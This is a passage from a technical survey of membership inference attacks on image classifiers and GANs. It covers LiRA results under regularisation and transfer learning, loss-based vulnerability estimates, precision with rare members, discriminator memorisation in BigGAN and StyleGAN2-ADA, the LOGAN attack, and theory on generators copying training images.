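| With fitted Gaussians | 5.6% |
| With queries on mirrored and shifted copies of the image | 8.4% |

The best earlier attack reached 2.2 per cent. On CIFAR-100, LiRA reached 27.6 per cent, compared with 7.4 per cent for the best earlier attack. An offline version, which needs less computation, trains shadow models only on data that excludes the candidate and measures how unusual the target model's confidence would be for a non-member. It reached 7.1 per cent on CIFAR-10.

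The attack also works without full knowledge of the target. It worked equally well when the shadow models and the target shared no training images, but less well when the attacker's images came from a different source. Using the wrong network design made little difference; for one pair of designs, the TPR fell from 5 to 4 per cent. Correctly guessing the target's data augmentation (the random shifts, flips and other changes applied to images during training) mattered most. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still describes LiRA as the state of the art when the attacker has enough shadow models.

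### Regularisation and transfer learning

In March 2026, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues argued that such results overstate the danger, because the networks under attack were far more confident about their training data than a well-made product would be. They repeated the attack with 256 shadow models, using each in turn as the target. They trained the baseline models as Carlini and colleagues had. A second version added stronger regularisation, or precautions against overfitting. For images, these were rotations, colour changes, 10 per cent dropout, more weight decay and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. A third version also used transfer learning, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuning it briefly on the new data.

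The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Purchase-100 (shopping records). In the table, the loss ratio is the test loss divided by the training loss, and the TPR is for the version of LiRA described above.

| Dataset and training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 99.94% | 93.63% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
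| CIFAR-10, regularised | 98.78% | 94.09% | 1.88 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised and transfer | 98.70% | 97.00% | 1.36 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 96.75% | 69.30% | 10.16 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, regularised | 79.75% | 68.24% | 1.50 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100, regularised and transfer | 92.71% | 83.56% | 1.84 | 2.4% |
| GTSRB, baseline | 99.30% | 98.69% | 1.37 | 0.3% |
| GTSRB, regularised and transfer | 99.29% | 98.94% | 1.01 | 0.1% |
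| Purchase-100, baseline | 99.70% | 94.91% | 1.70 | 4.5% |
| Purchase-100, regularised | 96.66% | 93.18% | 1.22 | 0.8% |

On CIFAR-10, regularisation cut the TPR by almost three quarters, and transfer learning cut it to a twentieth of the baseline. Both also raised test accuracy. Regularisation raised the training loss from 0.003 to 0.135, but the test loss only from 0.23 to 0.25. The network still classified nearly all its training images correctly, but with less confidence, which left LiRA less to detect.

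These reductions are a little smaller against an attacker who adapts. When there are few shadow models, Carlini and colleagues recommend a variant of LiRA that uses one variance for all images. This variant was weaker than the standard version on the baseline but stronger on the other CIFAR-10 networks, reaching 3.5 per cent with regularisation and 0.8 per cent with transfer learning. Regularisation alone also lowered accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-100 and nearly two on Purchase-100. The transfer-learning figures cover only the data used for fine-tuning, so they do not measure how much the network reveals about its original ImageNet images.

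A separate comparison on CIFAR-10 tested several precautions on a different network design. With only flips and shifts of the images, the loss ratio was 714 and the TPR was 8.5 per cent. Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, lowered the TPR to 5.9 per cent. Replacing Cutout with rotations, colour changes and CutMix lowered it to 1.9 per cent, while test accuracy stayed at about 93.7 per cent. Adding 50 per cent dropout to the Cutout network lowered the TPR to 1.0 per cent but reduced accuracy by nearly four percentage points. Extreme weight decay lowered the TPR to 0.1 per cent, no better than guessing, but the network classified only 19 per cent of test images correctly.

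Jebreel and colleagues found across 41 configurations that vulnerability rose with the loss ratio, and they suggest that developers monitor this ratio as an easily computed warning sign. It is more informative than the accuracy gap, but it does not rank every case correctly. The regularised CIFAR-100 network has a lower ratio than the regularised CIFAR-10 network but a slightly higher TPR.

### Estimating vulnerability from the losses

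An average loss combines thousands of easy examples with the few that LiRA can identify. In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) therefore look at the examples with the highest losses. Training and test examples come from the same source, so a network trained on neither would have high losses on equal shares of both. If a far smaller share of the training examples has high losses, training must have lowered the losses on some that would otherwise have been high. LiRA can identify these examples because the target's loss on them is low, while the loss of shadow models that never trained on them is high.

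A developer can estimate this share by finding the loss that only 0.1 per cent of training examples exceed, then measuring the percentage of test examples above it. If 20.1 per cent of test examples are above it, training has moved about 20 per cent of the training examples from high loss to low. For a given number of shadow models, LiRA identifies a fairly constant fraction of such examples, and this fraction grows as more shadow models are used. From experiments with up to 64 shadow models, Dodd and colleagues extrapolate that the TPR would be 0.75 times the percentage of test examples above the threshold with 128 models, and 0.88 times with 256. In this example, the TPR would be about 15 per cent with 128 models and 18 per cent with 256.

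The method uses the simple loss attack to recognise non-members, which that attack does well. Across 37 image classifiers, the method predicted LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1 per cent with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 8.6 points for the accuracy gap and 10.1 for the difference between average training and test loss. The calculation took a median of three seconds, whereas training 64 shadow models took about 21 hours on a graphics processor. The same formula somewhat overestimated the risk for text and tabular data.

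An error of 3.6 points is small for networks with a TPR of 20 or 30 per cent, but it is larger than the TPR of the regularised CIFAR-10 network. The method can therefore detect that a network is badly exposed, but it can't confirm that one is well protected. It is more dependable for comparing networks trained on the same dataset, which it ranked in almost the same order as LiRA did. It is a tool for developers because it needs the training set, and it does not identify which records are at risk.

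### Precision when members are rare

An attacker cares about precision, the share of "member" answers that are correct. It depends on the share of members among the candidates, π:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

If 1 per cent of 100,000 candidates are members and the FPR is exactly 0.1 per cent, the attack wrongly flags 99 of the 99,000 non-members. Against the baseline CIFAR-10 network, where the TPR is 10.3 per cent, it also flags 103 of the 1,000 members, so its precision is about 51 per cent. Against the network with transfer learning, where the TPR is 0.5 per cent, it flags only 5 members, and its precision is about 5 per cent.

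This calculation assumes that the attacker can set the FPR exactly. Earlier evaluations did so by choosing the threshold from the target's own scores on known members and non-members. Jebreel and colleagues instead used the median of the thresholds that would have given the intended FPR on the other 255 networks, and measured the resulting FPR and precision. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with an intended FPR of 0.1 per cent. Figures after ± are standard deviations across target networks.

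| Training | TPR | Actual FPR | Precision, 1% members | Precision, 10% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.2% | 0.101 ± 0.022% | 51.2% | 91.9% |
| Regularised | 2.8% | 0.189 ± 0.871% | 21.6% | 72.8% |
| Regularised and transfer | 0.6% | 0.112 ± 0.056% | 5.2% | 37.3% |

For the baseline, the borrowed threshold worked almost perfectly. For the regularised networks, the average FPR was nearly double the intended one, and the large standard deviation means that on some networks it was many times higher. An attacker wouldn't know whether the target was one of those networks. Average precision stayed close to what the formula gives for an FPR of exactly 0.1 per cent, so most of the decline from 51 to 5 per cent comes from the lower TPR.

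At an intended FPR of 0.001 per cent, the results are harder to interpret. Each network had about 25,000 non-members, so a single false positive means an FPR of 0.004 per cent. With thresholds taken from the target's own scores, the attack made no false positives, so its precision was 100 per cent by construction. With borrowed thresholds and members making up 1 per cent of the examples, average precision was 95 per cent for the baseline, 67 per cent with regularisation and 49 per cent with transfer learning. The standard deviations for the last two were 35 and 45 points, because precision is 100 per cent for a network with no false positives and far lower for one with a few. For a regularised network with an average TPR, one false positive reduces precision from 100 to about 36 per cent.

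Some attackers could calibrate better than this. An attacker needs only non-members to set an FPR, so one with thousands of records that certainly weren't in the training set could measure the target's scores on them directly. An attack with low precision can also still be useful. When 1 per cent of candidates are members, a precision of 22 per cent means a flagged person is 22 times as likely to be a member as a randomly chosen candidate. Jebreel and colleagues accept that a list of flagged people could guide further investigation, but say it would be weak evidence that any one person on it was a member.

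### Repeatability of the flagged sets

Developers sometimes use LiRA to find the records most in need of protection, which only makes sense if it picks out similar records each time. Jebreel and colleagues ran the same experiment on regularised CIFAR-10 networks 12 times, changing only the random seed. In each run, they collected the images that LiRA correctly flagged in at least one target network. At an FPR of 0.001 per cent, any two runs shared about half of their flagged images on average. Over all 12 runs, LiRA flagged 4,833 images at least once but only 367 (7.6 per cent) in every run. At an FPR of 0.1 per cent, it flagged 18,132 images at least once and 2,748 (15.2 per cent) in every run.

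Agreement among 12 runs is a strict test, because an image that falls just below the threshold in a single run drops out. Ranking images by how far apart their likelihood ratios were with and without the image in the training set gave steadier results, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 between runs. The 500 highest-ranked images still varied. Two runs shared 330 of them, and all 12 shared 134. However, about 90 per cent of the images that dropped out of the top 1 per cent in some run stayed within the top 6 per cent. A developer can therefore use LiRA to find a broad group of vulnerable images, but not to produce an exact list from one run.

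Poor repeatability doesn't protect the people exposed by the one trained network a company releases, even though another random seed would have exposed different people.

### Rare examples behind a low average

An attack with a TPR of 0.5 per cent still identifies about 130 of 25,000 training images. The average doesn't show whether these are the same unusual images every time the model is trained or a different random selection each time.

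Carlini and colleagues found that unusual examples are the most exposed. They added 1,000 images at a time to the CIFAR-10 training set and measured how far apart the scores were when the model was trained with and without each image. The gap was close to zero for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, larger for images of the same classes from another source, and largest for CIFAR-10 images with random labels. This pattern fits the earlier result from Aerni and colleagues, in which one example was far more exposed than the average.

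The repeated runs of Jebreel and colleagues show the same unevenness in regularised networks. At an intended FPR of 0.001 per cent, the average TPR was about 0.2 per cent, but 401 images were far more vulnerable in at least one run. In such a run, LiRA flagged the image in at least 64 of the 128 networks trained on it (a TPR of at least 50 per cent) and in none of the 128 others. No image met this standard in all 12 runs, so vulnerability at this level depended on the run as well as the image. Part of this variation may come from the threshold, which also shifted between runs.

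The low averages are good evidence that regularisation and transfer learning protect typical images, but much weaker evidence that they protect unusual ones. If accurate classifiers have to memorise the only example of a rare subtype, as Feldman argues, precautions that preserve accuracy may leave such examples exposed. Transfer learning could reduce the need for memorisation if the pretraining data already covered the subtype, which is more likely for animals and vehicles than for scans of a rare disease. Jebreel and colleagues warn that scarce data or uneven class sizes can bring back the difference in loss, and in those cases they recommend combining attacks like LiRA with formal guarantees such as differential privacy. Unlike Carlini and colleagues, they did not add unusual or mislabelled images to the training data of their regularised networks. Measuring the TPR on such images alone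 would directly test how well unusual records are protected.

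## GAN discriminators that recognise their training images

If a discriminator had learned how photographs generally differ from generated images, it would class new photographs as real about as often as its training photographs. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) compared the two rates for BigGAN, which generated the best ImageNet pictures of its time, in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*.

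### The BigGAN test

BigGAN's training tended to collapse. Image quality improved for more than a hundred thousand steps, then fell from its best to its worst within a few hundred. The discriminator's loss approached zero before the collapse and jumped when it happened, so Brock and colleagues tested whether the discriminator was memorising its training images. They took discriminators from before the collapse and measured the share of ImageNet images that each classed as real. This was above 98 per cent for training images and between 50 and 55 per cent for validation images, whichever precautions against overfitting they had used.

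This is a gap of at least 43 points, compared with 14 for the small Inception classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on true labels. An attacker who answers "member" whenever the discriminator classifies an image as real would have a TPR of 98 per cent and an FPR of 50 to 55 per cent. That attacker would be right 72 to 74 per cent of the time if half the candidates are members. If only one in a hundred is a member, about 2 per cent of the "member" answers would be correct. Ranking images by their exact scores might work much better, but Brock and colleagues report only the shares on each side of the threshold.

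The BigGAN paper does not regard the memorisation as a fault. It describes the discriminator's role as "not explicitly to generalize, but to distill the training data" and give the generator a useful signal. The results fit this view, since the generator produced excellent images even though its discriminator did no better than chance on new photographs. The generated images also looked clearly different from their nearest training images.

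### The cost of constraining the discriminator

Constraining the discriminator made training stable but the images worse. The main constraint that Brock and colleagues tried was the R1 gradient penalty, which they added to the discriminator's loss:

R1 = (γ/2) × E[‖∇D(x)‖²]

The average is over real images x, and ∇D(x) measures how steeply the score changes with small changes to the image. The penalty could in principle discourage memorisation, because a discriminator that scores a training image highly and similar images low must have a steep slope somewhere between them. At the usual strength, γ = 10, training no longer collapsed, but the Inception Score fell by 45 per cent. At γ = 1 it still fell by 20 per cent. Dropout and weight penalties had similar effects. Validation accuracy stayed near 50 per cent under every kind of regularisation, so these constraints stabilised training without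 making the discriminator generalise.

In an appendix to the paper, the researchers report that they stopped updating one of the two networks shortly before a collapse. When they froze the generator, the discriminator remained stable and its loss slowly fell towards zero. Freezing the discriminator instead made the generator collapse at once and drove the discriminator's loss above 300, compared with a normal range of 0 to 3. The generator was evidently producing images that the frozen discriminator scored as real although they looked nothing like photographs. The generator therefore benefits from the discriminator only while the discriminator keeps adapting.

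The same appendix suggests that memorisation may cause sudden spikes in the discriminator's weights. BigGAN uses the hinge loss, in which a real image contributes max(0, 1 − D(x)), where D(x) is now a raw score that can take any value. A real image with a score of 1.4 therefore has no effect on the weights. Once the discriminator has memorised nearly all its training images, almost all updates come from generated images, and these push scores down. Eventually the scores of many real images fall below 1, which causes a large correction to the weights.

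If this were the cause, raising the margin above 1 should help, because more real images would keep contributing to the loss, and so should giving the discriminator less capacity to memorise. But margins up to three times as large did not reduce the spikes or prevent collapse, and still larger ones made training unstable. A smaller discriminator, or one with dropout, produced worse results. The evidence that BigGAN's discriminator memorises is strong, but the role of memorisation in the collapses remains a conjecture.

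### Why unseen images score near chance

BigGAN's discriminators classed an intermediate share of validation images as real. A discriminator that stored its training images and rejected everything else would class almost none of them as real, while one that had learned to recognise photographs would class nearly all of them as real. The forum post *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?* discusses why the result fell between the two. Its author expected a figure near zero because validation images are not in the training set and nobody has optimised them to fool the discriminator.

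The author tentatively suggests that the network behaves arbitrarily on anything other than its training images and the generator's samples. The loss function allows this, because it rewards only high scores on the training images and low scores on the samples, and unseen photographs belong to neither set. One commenter, who admits to guessing, suggests that the discriminator learns a fuzzy region around each training image and that the generator, kept out of these regions, learns the general shape of the data by moving around them.

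The evidence of memorisation is the difference between the discriminator's results on training images and on new photographs. A figure of 50 per cent on new photographs is not suspicious by itself. If the generator matched the real data perfectly, the best possible discriminator would give every image a probability of one half, and its classifications of both new photographs and training images would be arbitrary.

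Adlam, Weill and Kapoor (2019), in *Investigating Under and Overfitting in Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*, found a similar failure and narrowed down its cause. They trained GANs on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured the discriminator's average score on real images minus its average score on generated ones. This difference was clearly above zero on the training images, but on test images it fluctuated around zero, as it would for a discriminator with random weights.

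Alongside each GAN they trained a second discriminator with the same design, loss and data but different starting weights. The generator received no gradients from it. This auxiliary discriminator generalised well, with little difference between training and test images. A third discriminator, trained from scratch against the finished generator, also generalised well. Neither the number of images nor the design of the network can therefore explain why the original discriminator failed.

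The original discriminator differs from a fresh one because the generator trained against it. Perhaps the generator learns to imitate every general feature of real images that this particular discriminator relies on. The discriminator could then lower its loss further only by using peculiarities of individual training images, which new photographs lack. This would explain why it cannot tell new photographs from generated images while a fresh discriminator can. Adlam and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and find it puzzling that the generator learns anything from a discriminator that fails so completely on new data. They also do not call the result overfitting, a term they reserve for cases where test performance gets worse as training performance improves. Their networks were much smaller than BigGAN and used a different loss, and the pattern was less clear on photographs of celebrities.

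### How too little data ruins the generator's feedback

BigGAN's generator improved despite its discriminator's memorisation, but with fewer images, the memorisation eventually stops the generator from learning. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020), Karras, Aittala and colleagues trained NVIDIA's StyleGAN2 on random subsets of FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs of faces. In every run, the FID fell at first as the faces became more realistic, then began to rise. It began to rise earlier when there were fewer images.

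StyleGAN2's discriminator gives each image a raw score, positive for "real" and negative for "generated". Early in training, the scores of real and generated images overlapped heavily. They then drifted apart in opposite directions from zero, and the FID began to worsen at about the time the overlap disappeared. Karras and colleagues also scored a validation set of real faces that the discriminator had not trained on. As the discriminator overfitted, the scores of these faces moved closer to those of generated images.

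With 10,000 training images, the gradients the generator received from the discriminator became very simple over time. The discriminator had come to rely on a handful of features, so the generator could raise its score by getting those right, even if its images were nonsense in every other respect.

Karras and colleagues propose two measures of how far this has gone. The first needs a validation set:

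r_v = (E[D_train] − E[D_val]) / (E[D_train] − E[D_gen])

The three averages are the discriminator's mean scores on training, validation and generated images. An r_v of 0 means no overfitting and 1 means complete overfitting. If the averages are 0.5, 0.4 and −0.5 early in training, then r_v = 0.1/1.0 = 0.1, and validation faces score almost like training faces. If they later become 3, −2 and −3, then r_v = 5/6, or about 0.83, and validation faces score almost like generated ones. The CIFAR-10 discriminators of Adlam and colleagues gave test images and generated images the same average score, so their r_v would be about 1.

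A developer with few images may not want to set any aside for validation. The second measure uses only the training images:

r_t = E[sign(D_train)]

The sign is +1 for a positive score and −1 for a negative one, so if 80 per cent of the training images score above zero, r_t = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. BigGAN's 98 per cent would give 0.96. Unlike r_v, r_t can't be used to distinguish memorisation from a bad generator. If every generated face is obviously fake, a discriminator that generalises perfectly will give all real faces positive scores, and r_t will be 1 while r_v is 0. In the experiments, however, both measures worked well as guides for preventing overfitting.

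### Adaptive discriminator augmentation

Data augmentation is the usual remedy for overfitting in a classifier. In a GAN, if a developer rotates only the real images, the generator learns to produce rotated images. Karras and colleagues instead alter every image, real or generated, just before it reaches the discriminator, both when they train the discriminator and when they update the generator. The discriminator very rarely receives the same version of a training image twice, which makes the image harder to memorise.

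A generator trained this way can still learn to produce unaltered images if enough of the images are left unaltered. Suppose images are turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, chosen at random. If this is done to every image, each orientation makes up a quarter of what the discriminator sees, and a generator of upside-down faces would go undetected. If it is done with probability 0.8, then 0.2 + 0.8/4, or 40 per cent, of the real faces are upright and 20 per cent are in each other orientation. A generator of upside-down faces would yield 40 per cent upside-down faces, which the discriminator could detect. The generator can match the real images only by producing upright faces. Karras and colleagues show that the same holds for many other alterations, and found that these were unlikely to leak into the generated images as long as the probability stayed below about 0.8.

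The best augmentation probability, p, depends on the dataset. Strong augmentation worked best with 2,000 faces, but every kind of augmentation did harm with 140,000 (the full collection plus mirror images). Adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA) therefore starts p at zero and adjusts it during training. After every four batches, or 256 images, the program computes r_t, then raises p by about 0.0005 if r_t is above 0.6 and lowers it by the same amount if r_t is below. At this rate, p can go from 0 to 1 within 500,000 images. The program goes through a series of shifts, rotations, rescalings and colour changes, applying each independently with probability p.

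The table gives the median FID over three runs on FFHQ.

| Training images | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN2 with ADA |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.16 | 21.29 |
| 5,000 | 49.68 | 10.96 |
| 10,000 | 30.74 | 8.13 |
| 30,000 | 12.31 | 5.46 |
| 70,000 | 5.28 | 4.30 |
| 140,000 | 3.71 | 3.81 |

Training on 5,000 images with ADA gave a better result than training on 30,000 without it. With only 2,000 images, p rose almost to 1, high enough that alterations can appear in the generated images, and quality began to decline once p passed about 0.5. Even so, ADA achieved an FID of 16.5 on this subset, against 78.8 without it and 67.2 with dropout adjusted automatically in the same way. Shrinking the discriminator generally made the results worse and did not prevent overfitting, as Brock and colleagues had also found.

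Karras and colleagues aimed to improve image quality and did not test whether an attacker could still identify the training set. With a target of 0.6, the discriminator gives positive scores to four out of five training images, and the FID does not measure how it would score new faces.

### Ranking candidates by the discriminator's score

If a discriminator scores its training images higher than other real images, anyone with a copy of it can use the scores to try to identify those training images. Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017) used this method in *LOGAN* to carry out the first membership inference attacks on generative models. The attacker has a collection of candidate images and knows that n of them were in the training set. The attacker runs every candidate through the discriminator and labels the n highest-scoring images as members. The attack does not require training shadow models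 or any other model.

They attacked three types of GAN. DCGAN is an early design built from convolutional networks, the standard kind for images. DCGAN+VAE combines it with a variational autoencoder. In BEGAN, the discriminator compresses and reconstructs each image, then scores it by the quality of the reconstruction. The training sets were a random tenth of CIFAR-10 (6,000 images), a random tenth of Labeled Faces in the Wild, or LFW (1,323 of its 13,233 face photographs from the web), and all the LFW photographs of the ten people who appear most often. They also trained a DCGAN on retina scans of diabetic patients.

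The table gives the percentage of the training set that the attacker found. The black-box version of the attack is for attackers who have only the generator.

| Training set | Guessing | DCGAN | DCGAN+VAE | BEGAN | DCGAN, black-box | DCGAN+VAE, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random tenth | 10 | 100 | 80 | 19 | 37 | 20 |
| LFW, random tenth | 10 | 100 | 100 | 62 | 40 | 38 |
| LFW, ten people | 12 | 98 | 97 | 60 | 63 | 63 |
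| Retina scans | 20 | 95 | – | – | 22 | – |

After 400 passes through its 6,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the DCGAN discriminator ranked all of them above every image it had not been trained on, giving a TPR of 100 per cent at an FPR of zero. On the random LFW photographs, this took 250 passes. LiRA achieved a TPR of only 8.4 per cent at an FPR of 0.1 per cent against a CIFAR-10 classifier, but that classifier had about four times as many training images and was trained with the usual precautions against overfitting.

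The attack was much less successful against BEGAN on CIFAR-10. Its success rate of 19 per cent means that the top 6,000 images contained 1,140 members and 4,860 non-members, for a TPR of 19 per cent and an FPR of 9 per cent. Hayes and colleagues conclude that GANs which generalise well also protect their data better. However, the attack identified 62 per cent of the random LFW photographs used to train BEGAN, so the design alone does not protect the data when the training set is very small.

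The attack's success also depends on how long the GAN is trained. On CIFAR-10, DCGAN+VAE leaked almost nothing for the first 250 passes through the training data, when the attack's success rate was 10 to 20 per cent, but the rate reached 80 per cent by pass 400. On the ten people, the success rate against DCGAN rose from 80 per cent after 100 passes to 98 per cent after 400. The generated faces became more realistic over the same period, so stopping early to protect the data would have meant worse images.

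Two of the training sets do not test memorisation fairly, because their members and non-members come from different sources. The ten-person training set contained every photograph of those ten people, so all the non-members showed somebody else. A discriminator could separate the two groups by recognising the people, even if it scored new photographs of them as highly as the training photographs. The GAN for retina scans trained on the scans with moderate to severe disease, which were about a fifth of the collection, so guessing would find 20 per cent of them. The non-members must have been mostly healthy or mildly affected eyes, and the attacker might have succeeded by detecting disease. The random tenths of CIFAR-10 and LFW are better evidence because they avoid this problem.

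### An attack without the discriminator

The black-box attacker trains a new GAN on samples from the target's generator, treating them as the real data, and then ranks the candidate images by the new discriminator's scores. If the target's generator has overfitted, its samples resemble its training images more than they resemble other real images. The new discriminator learns to score these samples highly, so it may also give higher scores to the training images.

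In its best-known result, the attack found 63 per cent of the training set when the GAN was trained on the ten most-photographed people in LFW, against 12 per cent for guessing. The attacker can succeed in this test by recognising faces, because a generator trained on ten people will produce faces like theirs. The attack found 40 per cent of the training set on random LFW photographs and 37 per cent on CIFAR-10. Those two figures are about four times the rate of guessing and show that some information about individual images had passed through the generator. On the retina scans the attack was barely better than guessing.

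When the attacker already knew the membership status of 30 per cent of the candidates, the success rate rose to 60 per cent on the random LFW photographs and 58 per cent on CIFAR-10. Two simpler approaches, measuring the pixel-by-pixel distance between candidates and generated samples and using shadow models, did no better than guessing. The black-box attack took about 42 minutes on one graphics card and needed 1.6 million samples, which Hayes and colleagues estimated would cost $2,352 at the prices of a commercial image service. Later researchers developed stronger attacks on generators.

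### Dataset size and length of training

Perfect identification of training images after 400 passes over 6,000 images is weak evidence about a GAN trained on a million. Hayes and colleagues defend their settings by noting that the original DCGAN paper used twice as many updates, adjusted for the size of the training set, and that GANs need hundreds of passes to produce good samples. They also report that the white-box attack remained almost perfect when the training set made up a larger share of the candidates. But when that share is 90 per cent, an attacker who guesses is already right nine times in ten, which leaves little room for the attack to do better.

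BigGAN is better evidence that a larger dataset alone does not prevent memorisation. Its discriminators memorised most of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, though they were also trained on each image many times. A typical run collapsed after 165,000 steps with batches of 2,048 images, which amounts to more than 250 passes through the dataset.

Brock and colleagues also trained BigGAN on 292 million images from JFT-300M, a private Google dataset. Half a million steps would cover this dataset only about three and a half times, so the models had much less opportunity to memorise individual images. These models did not collapse. The commenter on the forum post suspects that nobody ran the memorisation test on them. It would have been useful, because a large gap after so few passes would have been hard to explain.

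Some discriminators memorise little even in conditions that seem to favour memorisation. Chow, Samiullah and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music*, ran the white-box attack on MuseGAN, which generates music for five instruments. With half the data in the training set, the attacker found 50.4 per cent of the members on average, about the same as guessing. They then trained a second model ten times as long on a tenth of the data, expecting it to overfit, but the attacker found 11 per cent of the members on average and at most 13.4 per cent.

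Guessing would find only 10 per cent in the second case, so the attack did slightly better against the second model, though not by enough to be useful. Chow and colleagues nevertheless describe this result as even worse than the first. They suggest that music may resist membership inference more than images do. BEGAN's result on CIFAR-10 suggests that the design of the discriminator is another possible reason, and their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

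### Access to the discriminator

All the white-box results assume that the attacker has the discriminator, which developers seldom share. Brock and colleagues, for example, published only BigGAN's generators. Hayes and colleagues suggest that an attacker might get the discriminator through a data breach, or from a model that a company has compressed for mobile phones. The second route seems unlikely for a GAN, because an app that generates images does not need the discriminator.

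Fine-tuning is a better reason to share a discriminator. Karras and colleagues obtained much better results on small datasets when they started from a GAN already trained on other images. One variant, Freeze-D, keeps some layers of the pretrained discriminator fixed, so anyone using it needs a copy of that discriminator. Fine-tuning is still used in medicine, where small datasets are common and membership in them can be sensitive. *SkinGenBench* (2025) fine-tuned StyleGAN2 with ADA on images of skin lesions to produce extra training data for melanoma diagnosis, with a target of 0.7 for r_t. At that target, 85 per cent of the training images score above zero. A hospital that published such a model in full for others to fine-tune would also give them the discriminator, which the white-box attack requires.

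The developer always has the discriminator and can use the attack as an audit. It takes only one pass over the training images and a set of held-out images, whereas LiRA needs many shadow models. A poor ranking doesn't prove that the generator is safe to release, because the generator may leak in other ways. The generator also doesn't necessarily leak when the ranking is perfect: on CIFAR-10, DCGAN's discriminator identified all the members, but the black-box attack found only 37 per cent of them.

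### Discriminators in current image and video generators

Several developers who use adversarial training to distil a diffusion model into a faster generator report that their discriminators overfit or become unstable, but their evidence is mostly about image quality.

Many of these methods add noise to images before the discriminator sees them. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hybrid Distillation*, argue that too little or too much noise harms training. With very little noise, real and generated images remain easy to separate, and the discriminator can memorise particular real images or pick up trivial flaws. The generator then produces only a few kinds of image. With a lot of noise, all images look alike, and the discriminator gives the generator no useful signal.

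Peng and colleagues tested different ranges of noise, on a scale from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. The full range gave an FID of 2.43. Leaving out the noisiest fifth improved it to 2.31, but leaving out the noisiest three tenths made training fail, which fits the idea that too much training on nearly clean images is harmful. The discriminator also needs some nearly clean images, presumably to teach fine detail, because the FID worsened to 2.96 without the cleanest tenth and to 9.98 without the cleanest three tenths. They infer the memorisation from these results and illustrate it with a diagram, but they don't compare the discriminator's scores on training and held-out images.

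A theorem in *ZeroDiff++* (2026), a paper on classifiers for categories that have no training examples, also supports training discriminators on noisy data. Noise brings the training and validation sets closer together, which lowers the upper limit on the gap between the discriminator's results on the two. This gives a reason to expect a smaller gap but doesn't guarantee one in any particular network.

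R1, the gradient penalty that damaged BigGAN, has become a standard tool. *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025), which converts diffusion models into one-step generators, reports that R1 was important for preventing discriminator overfitting and improved the images considerably. Randomly altering the images made the results worse, possibly because the diffusion model had already been trained on altered images. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) describes a discriminator with billions of parameters as "prone to collapse". Exact R1 was impractical at that size, so the developers used an approximation that penalises any difference between the discriminator's scores for a real video and for the same video with a little noise added. The BigGAN experiments showed that collapse can have causes other than memorisation, so this paper is weaker evidence of overfitting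 than the first.

Lin and colleagues train their adversarial flow models from scratch on ImageNet, and they still use a gradient penalty, augment the discriminator's inputs and occasionally reset the discriminator. Augmentation lowered the FID from 3.98 to 3.86, and from 2.54 to 2.38 when a classifier also guided the generator. These gains are small compared with those Karras and colleagues got on a few thousand faces, as one would expect with over a million training images. The gains are not a measure of how well the discriminator recognises its training images. BigGAN's discriminators recognised nearly all of their training images while the generator was still improving.

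If a distilled model's discriminator memorises its training images, those images may be synthetic. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026), a survey, notes that some methods compare the student's output with real data and others with samples from the teacher. One video method, OSV, uses real videos in its first stage and teacher-generated videos in its second. If a discriminator has seen only the teacher's samples, it can memorise them, and an attack like LOGAN's would then identify synthetic images. The attack could expose a real person's photograph only if the teacher had reproduced it.

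## Whether GAN generators reproduce training images and people

An overfitted discriminator can lead the generator to reproduce training images, as the one-image example showed. How closely generators copy them in practice depends on how hard exact copying is to learn and on how many images and different people the training set contains.

### Why exact copying is hard to learn

Nagarajan, Raffel and Goodfellow (2018), in *Theoretical Insights into Memorization in GANs*, accept that a powerful discriminator pushes the generator towards the training set. But training uses a finite number of latent vectors, the lists of random numbers that the generator takes as input. A generator that outputs a training image for each of these may still output something else for a new one, so it will always copy only if the copying generalises to latent vectors not used in training.

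Suppose there are m training images and n latent vectors. For any generator, one can compare the share of the n training vectors that yield a copy with the share of all possible vectors that do. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, some generator among those that training could choose has a difference between these shares of at least

c₁ × m/n − c₂ × √(log(1/δ)/n)

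where c₁ and c₂ are constants. To guarantee that copying carries over to new latent vectors, n must therefore be many times larger than m. The proof assumes that:

- some function converts images into points spread evenly through a cube, with enough dimensions (on the order of log m) to keep the training images far apart, and an output is a copy if its point lies within a small distance of a training image's point;
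- the available generators are flexible enough to copy any training set on all n vectors, with an equal share of the vectors for each image;
- if every training image changes slightly, training still assigns each latent vector to the same image.

The last assumption may well fail for real GANs, whose training is unstable. The theorem rules out one standard way of guaranteeing memorisation when n is small, but it does not prove that a particular generator fails to memorise. The bound also becomes uninformative once n is much larger than m², because the second term shrinks more slowly than the first.

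In a small experiment, the researchers trained GANs on seven points in a plane, using a fixed set of latent vectors each time, until the outputs for those vectors matched the seven points. They then gave the GANs new latent vectors. When the fixed set was small, the new outputs formed a single blob covering all seven points. With a larger set, they formed a ring, and they fell on the seven points only when the set reached about 50,000 vectors. The researchers estimate from this that memorising 50,000 images could take on the order of 100 million latent vectors.

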